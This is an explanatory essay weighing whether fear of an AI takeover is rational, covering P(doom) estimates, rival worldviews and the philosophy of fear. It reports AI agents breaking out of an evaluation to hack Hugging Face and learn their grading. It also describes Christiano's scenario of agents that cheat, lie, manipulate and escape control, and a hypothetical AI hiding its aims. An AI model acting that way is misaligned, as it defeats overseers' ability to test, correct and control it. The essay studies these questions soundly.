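# Is Fear of an AI Takeover Rational? What the Case for It Would Have to Show

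## What do people who fear an AI takeover believe will happen?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. People who fear one generally expect companies to keep improving their systems until some outperform people, whether working alone or together, at nearly all mental work. Researchers call this level of ability superintelligence. They think companies cannot fully choose what goals such a system ends up with, so some systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, a problem researchers call misalignment. They expect the misaligned systems to then take control, and people to be unable to win it back.

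Saying that a system has aims need not imply that it has feelings. A chess program aims at checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that lead there, however its opponent replies. People who fear an AI takeover are worried about systems that steer events in the world in the same way.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave one of the more detailed versions in a series of lectures. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that after a takeover AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen has against the US military. In his scenario, AI systems inside the AI companies begin to do AI research, progress speeds up, and soon there are billions of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on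 their own) that outdo the best humans at almost everything. Because their training rewarded high scores, some of them have learned to cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. A large group of agents then escapes human control and uses its lead in hacking, persuasion, robotics or weapons to prevent humans from ever regaining it. Christiano sees a high risk of this within three years and some risk within one.

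Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, as Common Dreams reports in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thinks a good outcome is possible, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path". Critics can dispute each premise in the takeover story.

### Takeover, extinction, misuse and everyday harm

A takeover would not have to kill anyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during one or soon after, but he counts the end of human self-determination as a disaster even if everybody lives. Humanity could also go extinct without a takeover if a few people used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes both outcomes as existential risks, meaning threats from which humanity could never recover its full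 potential. It reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's people but still leave room for recovery, so that the survivors can build better safeguards.

The pathogen is a case of misuse, in which a person wants the harm and the AI system helps. In a takeover, the system acts against what people want, including the people who built it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *International AI Safety Report*, which lists malicious use as one category and puts loss of control under malfunctions. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they judged the systems of early 2026 incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The dispute is therefore mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

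Everyday harms from AI are also different from a takeover. Grey and Segerie point to a public database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and give car crashes, biased hiring software and leaks of private data as examples of everyday harms. Nobody disputes that these happen, but counting them gives little idea how likely a takeover is, and a person can worry a great deal about one without worrying about the other. The different kinds of risk can still overlap. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can corrupt an AI system's training and so produce misalignment.

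### Who counts as a doomer

"Doomer" is an often pejorative word for someone who takes the prospect of an AI takeover seriously. People use it for three different beliefs: that an AI catastrophe is plausible enough to act on, that it is highly probable, or that it is inevitable.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). That makes him a doomer in at least the "plausible" sense, though someone with this view can still expect humanity to survive.

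Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think catastrophe is very likely. Yudkowsky told a New York Times reporter that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing the reporter, according to the newspaper's profile of 12 September 2025 (opening reproduced in Currier 2025). Soares gave Sigal Samuel a figure "above 95 percent" for her Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. He objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss gravity risk but shout for someone to stop the car.

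Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not call the outcome inevitable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Ethics Unwrapped notes in *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* that they also say people can still prevent its creation. Yudkowsky came closer to fatalism in 2022, when he called survival "unattainable", as quoted in Lawfare. Three years later, he was co-writing a book to recruit people to help prevent superintelligence.

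A criticism of one of these beliefs may not apply to the others. The objection that nobody can be 99 percent sure about a machine that does not exist is a serious one against Yudkowsky, but it does not affect Hubinger's claim. The objection that society should not reorganise itself around a modest chance of disaster applies to people with estimates like Hubinger's, while Soares would reply that the chance is not modest. The charge of fatalism applies only to people who have given up, not to those still calling for a halt.

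### What the published numbers measure

P(doom) is a person's credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 100 percent, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. If someone's credences are well calibrated, about 70 percent of the claims to which they give 70 percent turn out to be true. The term "P(doom)" may go back to a Boston programmer in 2009, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, and Yudkowsky later popularised it.

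The term P(doom) became widely used in September 2026, when Hubinger's post spread far beyond the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that "10 percent" may simply mean "very uncertain" inside a laboratory, while to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like, since forecasters normally choose a measurable outcome, set a deadline and wait. He describes one attempt to do better, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems make the forecasts and also predict smaller disasters that people can check.

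| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills humanity | Samuel |
| Nate Soares | above 95% | Superintelligence kills humanity | Samuel |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | A takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | Christiano |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | Axios |
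| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Shendruk |
| AI forecasters | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Harford |
| Yann LeCun, former AI chief at Meta | no number | Doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

Lists of such figures usually enter LeCun at less than 0.01 percent, so the full range runs from almost nothing to near certainty.

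Part of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Christiano's even odds are for AI taking control, whether or not anyone dies, and they assume a headlong pace of development that he hopes companies will avoid. Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying by 2036, so the two men could agree on every detail and still give these numbers. But Hubinger's estimate does conflict with the AI forecasters'. If AI has killed all humans by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so nobody can consistently give the first more than a 10 percent chance and the second less than 5 percent.

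The figures are also less precise than they appear. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Hinton's personal estimate of more than 50 percent in 2024. In 2026 he called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and said, in Harford's account, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent and considers that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which also reports a survey of AI researchers with a median of 10 percent. Deadlines can change when they are repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then paraphrases it as "by 2030". Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model or class of similar past events supports any of the numbers, including his own.

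### The view that AI is a normal technology

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They hold that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them each take time.

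They dispute an early step in the takeover story. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene. Many limits on a system's power also lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

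One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that impacts may arrive gradually at first even if the technology is not normal. This is logically correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the causes of delay as well as on the record so far. The events of 2026 troubled them more. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had trusted companies too readily to take basic precautions. This is a significant concession, since they had located the risks in deployment. They also claim that the incident supports their view, because the agents misbehaved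 in plain sight while still far from able to do serious harm, as one would expect if dangers grow continuously and give warning.

Samuel found the two accounts hard to weigh against each other and concluded that each is a worldview, in which assumptions, values and ways of reading evidence support one another. Her title applies this description only to the doomers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it for their own view, and say that their essay states a worldview "rather than defending a proposition".

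### Evidence and stakes: a smoke alarm

Both camps state their disagreement in the language of probability, which a kitchen smoke alarm can illustrate with some invented numbers. A dangerous fire breaks out in the kitchen on 10 of every 10,000 evenings. Before the owner hears anything, her credence that there is a fire tonight should therefore be 0.001. This is her prior, the credence she holds before considering a given piece of evidence. The alarm sounds on 90 percent of evenings with a fire and on 3 percent of evenings without one, mostly because of toast. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30, which means the alarm is 30 times as likely to sound if there is a fire as if there is none.

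Tonight it sounds. Over the 10,000 evenings it would sound on 9 of the 10 with a fire and on about 300 of the 9,990 without, so about 9 alarms in 309 mean a fire. The same sum in odds is

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 30 = \frac{30}{999},$$

which is a credence of about 3 percent. The evidence has raised her credence almost thirtyfold, and a fire is still improbable. If a second alarm in the hall goes off too, it adds little, because the same toast sets off both.

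An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that staying in her chair during a fire would cost her £200,000, and that walking to the kitchen would prevent the loss but be as unwelcome as losing £1. If the probability of a fire is about 2.9%, staying put has an expected cost of about £5,800, so she should get up even though she believes there is no fire.

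A sceptical contributor to *The basic argument for AI safety*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes both inputs to the AI version of this calculation. The contributor argues that the prior for superintelligence in any one decade should be far below 1 percent, and that progress in today's language models is not good evidence because they lack abilities that a general intelligence would need. The second claim puts the likelihood ratio close to 1, as if the kitchen alarm would ring either way. Someone who thinks that language models lead towards superintelligence gives the same progress a much higher ratio. Neither has a record like the 10,000 evenings in the kitchen example to check their estimates against.

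Because so many lives are at stake, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction from AI has a large expected value. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives this as his reason for agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is right for a world of more than eight billion people if he means 0.1 percentage points, but it does not establish that mathematicians can make that cut. Gowers also says that he does not really know how worried he should be.

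### Danger, fear and good faith

Whether a fear is reasonable is a separate question from whether the danger is real. A homeowner who jumps up at a smoke alarm is reasonable even if the cause turns out to be toast. A neighbour who fears a fire because of a dream is unreasonable, even if the house burns down that night. Good faith is a third question, since a salesman may hide how often his alarms go off falsely and there may still be a fire.

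Debates about AI often mix up these questions. Axios reports that some people see Hubinger's post as fear marketing because it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If they are right, that is evidence against Hubinger's good faith, but not evidence that anyone can control a superintelligence. Shendruk's objection that no data support Hubinger's 10 percent estimate bears on whether the estimate is reasonable, but the danger could still be smaller or larger than he thinks. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and says that they have left some high school students depressed. The students' distress is a reason to speak carefully, but only his claim that the fears are wrong concerns the danger. Likewise, a company that sells AI products has a motive to call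 the danger small, but the danger may in fact be small.

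## When is a fear of AI takeover rational?

A critic who calls the fear of an AI takeover irrational could mean that there is no danger, that the frightened person has no good evidence of one, that the fear is too strong, or that it does the person more harm than good. Philosophers of emotion assess these criticisms separately, and one can apply to a fear when the others do not.

### What makes a fear rational

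A fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and warranted if the person's evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion gives the example of a swimmer who fears a lifelike replica of a shark. Her fear is warranted but not fitting, like that of a homeowner who fears a fire when toast has set off the alarm.

The AI systems that people fear do not exist yet, so nobody can check whether the danger of a takeover is real. For now, critics can only ask whether the evidence warrants the fear. Blatter (2024), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, explains why ignorance can be enough to make a fear appropriate. He starts from a common definition, on which fear is fitting if the probability of harm to something valued is above zero and below one. He then imagines an investor whose phone dies just as her broker is telling her that the stock market has crashed. Her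 money is already lost or already safe, and the only uncertainty is that she doesn't know which. Yet her fear does not seem mistaken. Blatter concludes that philosophers should explain fitting fear in terms of warranted fear, and not the other way round.

The danger from AI may be like the investor's money. It may already be either true or false that present training methods lead to systems nobody can control. People who don't know which can still have good reason to be afraid.

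Blatter starts from a definition of fear under which a harm that is certain to happen calls for dread or despair instead, though he admits that this is controversial. On this definition, Soares's estimate of "above 95 percent" still leaves room for fear because it falls short of certainty.

A fear can also be directed at the right thing but be too strong or too weak. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* (2021), the philosopher James Fritz describes a "Terrible Lottery" in which someone has entered you against your will. If your slip is drawn from among 1,000, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Fritz thinks that some anxiety is fitting here, and that some would still be fitting with 100,000 slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia, however, calls fear of flying unfitting because accidents are so improbable. The two verdicts are compatible if whether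 a fear is fitting depends on how strong it is. Leaving the possessions aside, entrants would spend an average of about two hours in solitary with 1,000 slips and just over a minute with 100,000, so the second lottery may warrant slight anxiety but not panic.

The same goes for a takeover. One person may think it has a 10 percent chance of happening and another a 0.01 percent chance, a thousand times smaller. If they care equally about the outcome and are equally frightened, at least one of them is too frightened, or not frightened enough, for what he believes.

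Whether a fear helps is a separate question from whether it fits the danger. The encyclopedia describes someone in a burning house who panics, ignores the fireman's directions and runs through the nearest door into the one part of the house with no exit. His fear fits the danger, but he dies because of it. Fear can also be useful, since it draws people's attention to a threat and motivates them to find out whether it is real. If someone sleeps badly because of AI and would be happier not thinking about it, she has a reason to think about something else, but her distress isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

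### Anxiety, and fear against one's own judgement

Some anxiety is about a particular possibility, such as a gas leak in the flat, and some is not about anything in particular. Fritz draws this distinction to set the unfocused kind aside. A person may feel uneasy whenever AI is in the news without being able to say what she thinks will happen. Nobody can test her unease against the evidence, because she has not made a claim. To fear a takeover, she has to think that certain systems might do certain things, and others can then assess how likely that is.

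On Fritz's account, even focused anxiety is easy to justify. He holds that anxiety is fitting whenever an outcome would be bad and a person's evidence does not settle whether it will happen. Cancer, war, car accidents and identity theft all qualify, so nearly everyone has grounds for far more anxiety than would be good for them. It is therefore a rather weak claim that anxiety about a takeover is fitting.

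Fritz (2022) argues in *Hope, Worry, and Suspension of Judgment* that worrying about something is fitting only if it is rational to suspend judgement about whether it is true. His earlier paper gives murder by Bigfoot as an example of something he can rationally believe will not happen. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, and have good enough evidence to rule it out, then worrying about a takeover by a superintelligence is no more fitting than worrying about murder by Bigfoot, however terrible the takeover would be. Anyone defending this worry therefore needs to give reasons for taking the possibility seriously, and cannot rely only on how bad a takeover would be.

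Some fears persist after a person has decided there is no danger. Philosophers call these recalcitrant emotions. In *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, Majeed gives the example of someone who fears the dog next door while judging it harmless. One explanation is that the brain can produce fear by a slow route through the cortex, which involves conscious experience of the thing feared, or by a quick, crude route that bypasses the cortex. A person who sees a snake may therefore start to feel afraid before she has judged whether it is dangerous.

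This explanation works less well for AI, because people usually come to fear a takeover by reading about it or imagining it. They can still end up in the same position as Fido's neighbour. Someone might judge that a takeover has a one in a million chance and lie awake over it anyway. The philosopher Michael Brady, whom Majeed discusses, says that we expect such a person either to stop being afraid or to change her mind. Majeed doubts that philosophers can yet say exactly what kind of irrationality is involved, but her fear does conflict with her own judgement. Someone who lies awake because he thinks the chance is 10 percent has no such conflict, though he may be wrong about the 10 percent.

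A lack of fear can also conflict with a person's beliefs. If someone cares about staying alive and sincerely thinks there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade, we would expect her to feel some fear. Critics therefore sometimes doubt the sincerity of people who calmly give such estimates. But fear is unpleasant and often useless, so a calm person may have learned to live with her estimate.

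### How feelings change estimates of risk

Psychological research gives critics a stronger argument than simply pointing out that doomers are afraid. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people's decisions about risk depend on what they feel when deciding, as well as on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, and that these feelings often differ from their considered view of the risk.

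In a well-known experiment, Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that leading people to see a technology as riskier made them judge it less beneficial, and leading them to see it as more beneficial made them judge it less risky. The correlation was −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, but the interval ran from −0.92 to −0.30, so its strength was quite uncertain. The usual explanation is that bad news makes people dislike the technology, and they then judge both its risks and its benefits by that dislike. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic and colleagues, 2021) reports two larger replications, which found a strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits across three technologies.

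If people treat AI in the same way, someone who hates what chatbots have done to student essays may find a takeover more believable, even though the two are unrelated. Someone who loves using AI at work would find a takeover less believable for an equally bad reason, so the experiment favours neither sceptics nor doomers.

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how awful an outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is. Makani et al. (2024) describe an experiment in which Pachur and colleagues asked Swiss students to imagine side effects of medicines, such as memory loss and diarrhoea. The students said how much they would pay to avoid each one. The researchers then used each student's answers to build choices that involved strong feelings and matching choices that did not.

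To illustrate the design with invented numbers, suppose a student would pay 40 francs to avoid memory loss and 10 francs to avoid diarrhoea. One drug has a 10 percent chance of causing memory loss, and another has a 60 percent chance of causing diarrhoea. The first drug has an expected cost of 4 francs and the second of 6, so she should take the first. She then faces the same choice with money: a 10 percent chance of losing 40 francs, or a 60 percent chance of losing 10. If she accepts the risk of losing 40 francs but refuses the drug that might damage her memory, her values cannot explain the difference, because the researchers set the losses to the amounts she said she would pay. The thought of memory loss has led her to neglect its low probability. Makani et al. cite this experiment and several others as evidence that people make worse decisions when the outcomes provoke strong feelings.

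Not all of the evidence has held up. One study they cite, Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), proposed that people's decisions follow probabilities less closely when the outcomes stir strong feelings. It predicted that more people would choose an emotionally attractive prize, such as a kiss from a film star, over cash when both were unlikely than when both were certain. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Many Labs 2*, which repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records the result as a failure. The difference was tiny and in the opposite direction from the one predicted (an odds ratio of 0.87, where 1 would mean no difference, and a standardised difference of −0.08). This counts against the general theory, but less against the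 claim that frightening outcomes make people neglect probability, since Klein and colleagues tested a pleasant outcome.

Probability neglect would explain why someone might say the odds don't matter because AI could kill everyone. It does not explain Gowers's argument, because he multiplies the number of lives by a change in probability, and people who neglect probability don't do that. It is also hard to show that anyone is ignoring the true probability of a takeover, because no one has been told what it is, whereas the experimenters told participants the probability of the side effects.

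### Hanson's diagnosis

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most fear of AI is really fear of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023), he writes that people are vaguely optimistic about the future but become deeply uncomfortable when someone shows them a strange one in plausible detail. They usually protect themselves by dismissing such visions as science fiction, but systems like ChatGPT made this harder.

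Hanson then argues that our descendants would not share our values even without AI. Human cultures have changed enormously over the last 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technological and economic change, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People alive today might therefore live to see powerful humans whose values they find alien. If so, he asks, why fear AI systems so much more than those humans? Most people who answered him said that future humans would still share far more of our values than AI systems would, but he thinks they could not explain why.

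In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson calls this attitude "othering", meaning treating a group with suspicion or hostility because it seems different. He attributes it partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, which ignorance makes worse.

Hanson has other arguments besides the diagnosis. He expects many companies to supply many AI systems, test them heavily and pay for their failures, so that the systems behave roughly as customers want. He thinks the main reason humans rarely start violent revolutions is fear of punishment, not kindness, so an AI system's lack of kindness need not matter much. He also argues that AI systems that seized everyone else's property would have to worry that a later coalition would seize theirs. He accepts that such a revolution is possible and could kill most humans, but he doesn't think AI makes it especially likely.

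Andrew Ng, who runs the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, offers a different explanation in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He points out that warnings attract attention and investors, and can help large companies burden their competitors with regulation. He has also seen people begin with mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist, then keep going because they want to seem consistent. Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

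Hanson and Ng offer thin evidence about who fears a takeover and why. Hanson draws on four decades among futurists and on replies from his Twitter followers, and Ng draws on people he has watched. Neither cites a study of the personality traits that go with the fear. To be useful, such a study would need researchers to ask about takeover specifically, since people worry about AI for many other reasons, and to measure how well participants knew the arguments. Even if they found that anxious people were more afraid of a takeover, anxiety might have led those people either to exaggerate the danger or to notice it.

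### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's charge seriously and reconstructs it in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). In his reconstruction, people who worry about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to murder everyone or overthrow the government, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. The charge is that neither belief is true, so the extra fear must be an arbitrary preference for our own kind.

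This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that AI systems are no more dangerous than future humans. If they are more dangerous, fearing them more is not arbitrary. Hanson has to show that the doomers' stated reasons are bad before he can attribute their fear to prejudice, and once he has shown that, he no longer needs the charge of prejudice to win the argument.

Carlsmith thinks that Hanson has not shown this. Hanson claims that companies will train AI systems to fit into the human economy, and infers too quickly that the systems will have roughly human values. He also takes for granted that laws will keep protecting humans when AI systems hold most of the hard power. The threat of punishment restrains people who can't defeat the police, but it is much less clear whether it would restrain those who can.

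As for othering, Carlsmith notes that people like Yudkowsky do not care whether a mind is made of silicon, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AI systems. Nor is it always wrong to fear someone for being different. If Bob differs from you because he likes to murder people, you should be afraid of Bob getting power. Hanson says that emulations of human brains running on computers would undercut many fears about AI for people who, like him, see them as far more "human" than other AI. So he also seems to draw a line, favoring minds like ours whether or not they are biological.

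Carlsmith finds more merit in Hanson's point about future humans. If their values would drift until we found their world worthless, we would have a second problem alongside AI, and perhaps a reason to exert more control over the future in general. We would not have a reason to relax about AI. Carlsmith is uncomfortable with this conclusion and thinks people who work on AI safety should be too, because attempts to control what later generations value have an ugly side.

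One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks it leaves out part of Hanson's case. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. AI systems may likewise fail to unite against humans. Another commenter replies that this helps only if many of the systems are reliably on our side. If none are, humans could lose out whether or not the systems cooperate.

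### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Hanson and Ng both offer material for a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Suppose an airline passenger is convinced that the wing of her plane is cracked, and the only reason is that she watched a film about a plane crash last night. The film would have frightened her just as much if the wing were sound. In the terms of the smoke alarm example, her fear has a likelihood ratio of

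$$\frac{P(\text{she is afraid} \mid \text{the wing is cracked})}{P(\text{she is afraid} \mid \text{the wing is sound})} = 1,$$

so nobody can learn anything about the wing from it, including her. She should give up her conviction. But if another passenger concludes that the wing must therefore be sound, he commits the genetic fallacy, which is to judge whether a claim is true by where the belief in it came from. The film is not evidence about the wing in either direction.

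Now suppose she looks out of the window and sees a crack. She may have looked only because of the film, but what she saw does not depend on it. If the steward says "you only think that because of the film", he commits the genetic fallacy too, and if he says it to avoid looking, he is also guilty of what the philosopher Peter Suber calls logical rudeness.

A debunking argument therefore works only if the belief would have arisen whether or not it was true, and the person has no other good reason for it. In an intermediate case, the film has made her so nervous that she mistakes a scratch for a crack, which is a good reason for someone calmer to check. Much of the argument over AI is like this, because its premises are difficult to check and a frightened person may find a weak one convincing. So may someone whose friends present only one side's arguments.

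Doomers can support their fear with claims about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers will probably build superintelligence and will have little say over its goals. *Are you just pessimistic?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that most of the futures it could steer towards are bad. Each of these claims could be false, but whether it is doesn't depend on the mood of the people who make it.

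### Are Yudkowsky and Soares afraid of change?

Hanson's diagnosis of fear of change may be right about the public, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, at least if they describe themselves accurately. If fear of change explained their views, they ought to fear other new technologies too. They write that they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology and nanotechnology, among others, and somewhat less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. Nuclear power and human genetic engineering are Hanson's two examples of technologies the public rejected out of fear of change.

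Yudkowsky's history supports the same conclusion. According to Samuel's essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, he first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, but changed his mind after studying how hard it would be to steer. He still thinks a superintelligence could in principle be given human values, and that such a system would be desirable because it could help humanity settle in another solar system before the sun dies.

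A critic can accept all this and still suspect a different bias. Yudkowsky once thought that superintelligence would transform everything for the better, and he now thinks that it would destroy everything. In both periods he has believed that it is possible and would be immensely powerful, so his change of mind does not show that he examined that belief without prejudice. The suspicion is fair, but to make it an objection the critic would have to say what is wrong with the belief.

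Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that people can settle the matter by comparing the number of optimistic stories with the number of pessimistic ones. If someone predicted that in 200 years there would be exactly eight whales, all of them purple, a novelist could invent hundreds of ways for this to happen. It would still be absurd to give the prediction a fifty-fifty chance, because the outcome is too specific to come about unless something powerful is aiming at it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a future in which superintelligent systems are good for humans is specific in the same way.

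The whale example is a good answer to anyone who takes a middle position just because there are stories on both sides, but it doesn't show that good futures are like purple whales. Companies and their customers are aiming for AI systems that are good for them. Hanson thinks this will mostly be enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies cannot succeed, and neither optimism nor pessimism can settle that disagreement.

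### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics have motives too. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, calls the development of AI "far from a risk that we should fear" and says that it is a moral obligation. The firm stands to make money if people agree, so it would have a reason to say this even if AI were dangerous. Ng's business depends on enthusiasm for AI, and he openly describes himself as strongly in favour of the AI community. An investor's lack of fear is therefore weak evidence of safety, just as a warning from a company that is raising money is weak evidence of danger.

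The profit motive may explain why a company seeking investment calls its own product dangerously powerful, but it does not easily explain why some people want governments to ban the product. It also does not explain the views of sceptics in universities who have nothing to sell.

Wishful thinking is a more general problem for sceptics, because almost everyone hopes there will be no takeover. People deceive themselves when a wish leads them to believe something against the evidence, and the wish to go on living is one of the strongest people have. It would make people more likely to dismiss the danger even if the danger were real.

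People also dismiss frightening predictions out of habit. Hanson describes the faith that usually keeps people calm about the future as "That's all science fiction; it can't really happen." This habit has served people well because most frightening predictions turn out to be false, which is a good reason to start with a low prior. But someone who dismisses every such prediction would also dismiss a true one, so his dismissal adds nothing to that prior. He would have to look at AI in particular to go beyond it.

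Many sceptics have given reasons for their view, and the debunking argument doesn't defeat those reasons, just as it doesn't defeat the sight of a cracked wing as a reason to fear a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor may be hopeful by temperament and still be right about how long a hospital takes to change the way it works.

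## What is the difference between being fearful and refusing to argue?

A patient who finds a lump may be terrified and still ask her doctor good questions, such as how often lumps like hers turn out to be cancer and how often the scan is wrong. If the doctor tells her she is just anxious and sends her home, he has refused to argue, even though he is the calmer of the two. He may be right that she is anxious, but that doesn't answer her questions about the lump.

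Critics who say that doomers offer fear in place of argument are treating being fearful and refusing to argue as one failing. Fear is a feeling, while refusing to argue is a way of responding to disagreement. We can find out whether someone is refusing to argue by looking at what she says after an objection, however frightened she sounds.

### Suber on logical rudeness

In *Logical rudeness*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1987) uses the title phrase for one way of refusing to argue, which is to give responses that spare a person from having to address a criticism directly. Pw201 quotes his list of the main types in *Logical Rudeness*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong.

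Suppose someone holds a theory that includes an explanation of why other people reject it. A critic gives a reason to think the theory is false. The believer applies the explanation to her and says she only thinks so because she is ignorant, mad or corrupt. He has not said whether her reason is good, and he thinks his theory entitles him to skip that question.

In Suber's main type of logical rudeness, the believer dismisses critics with a theory of error or insanity. In another, he explains criticism as behaviour instead of answering it. He may also refuse to let the critic step outside the theory to discuss it, so that whatever she says is just something else for the theory to describe. In *Discovering Logical Rudeness*, Pilgrim describes an extreme case he learned about from his philosophy professor, the belief that thinking is a disease. Nobody can argue you out of this belief, because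 every argument involves thinking and so counts as another symptom. Pilgrim contrasts this with Kant, who savaged earlier philosophers and believed he had everything worked out, but whose system did not stop anyone from arguing with it. Great confidence, such as Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 percent, is therefore not rude in itself.

Each side of the AI debate can dismiss the other with a theory about its psychology. Doomers can say that all sceptics are in denial because they can't bear to think about extinction, and sceptics can say that all doomers are afraid of change. Either theory may be right, but it doesn't answer the other side's reasons.

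Suber says a person can be logically rude only after a critic has set out a criticism. He also says that rudeness protects the person from changing his mind, but it does not show that his theory is false or protect it from refutation, since the anxious patient may turn out not to have cancer. Suber adds that dismissing an opponent as rude to avoid answering him is also rude. The charge that doomers refuse to argue can therefore become an excuse for not reading them.

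### Yudkowsky's wider use of the term

*Logical Rudeness* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extends the idea to people who never call their critics mad but keep changing the subject. In an invented example, Dana tells Sam that humans will lose control of AI because a system will improve itself overnight, before anyone can react. Sam objects that the system would need new chips, which take months to make. Dana replies that the speed doesn't matter, because the system will hide its aims until it's too powerful to stop. Sam says that researchers could catch it by running tests that it doesn't recognise as tests. Dana then returns to her first claim, saying that they won't have time for tests because the system will improve itself overnight.

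Dana has replied politely each time, but she has used each claim to avoid the objection to the other, and she still hasn't answered Sam's point about the chips. It's fine to have two reasons for a conclusion. She could have said, "You may be right about the chips, so let's suppose it takes a year." She would then have had to explain how the system could get through a year of tests.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who planned to build a generally intelligent AI system within five years and put no effort into making it safe. The person claimed that all AI systems are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky made progress in arguing against this, the person said that safety was clearly too hard anyway, and when that claim became hard to defend, he went back to the first.

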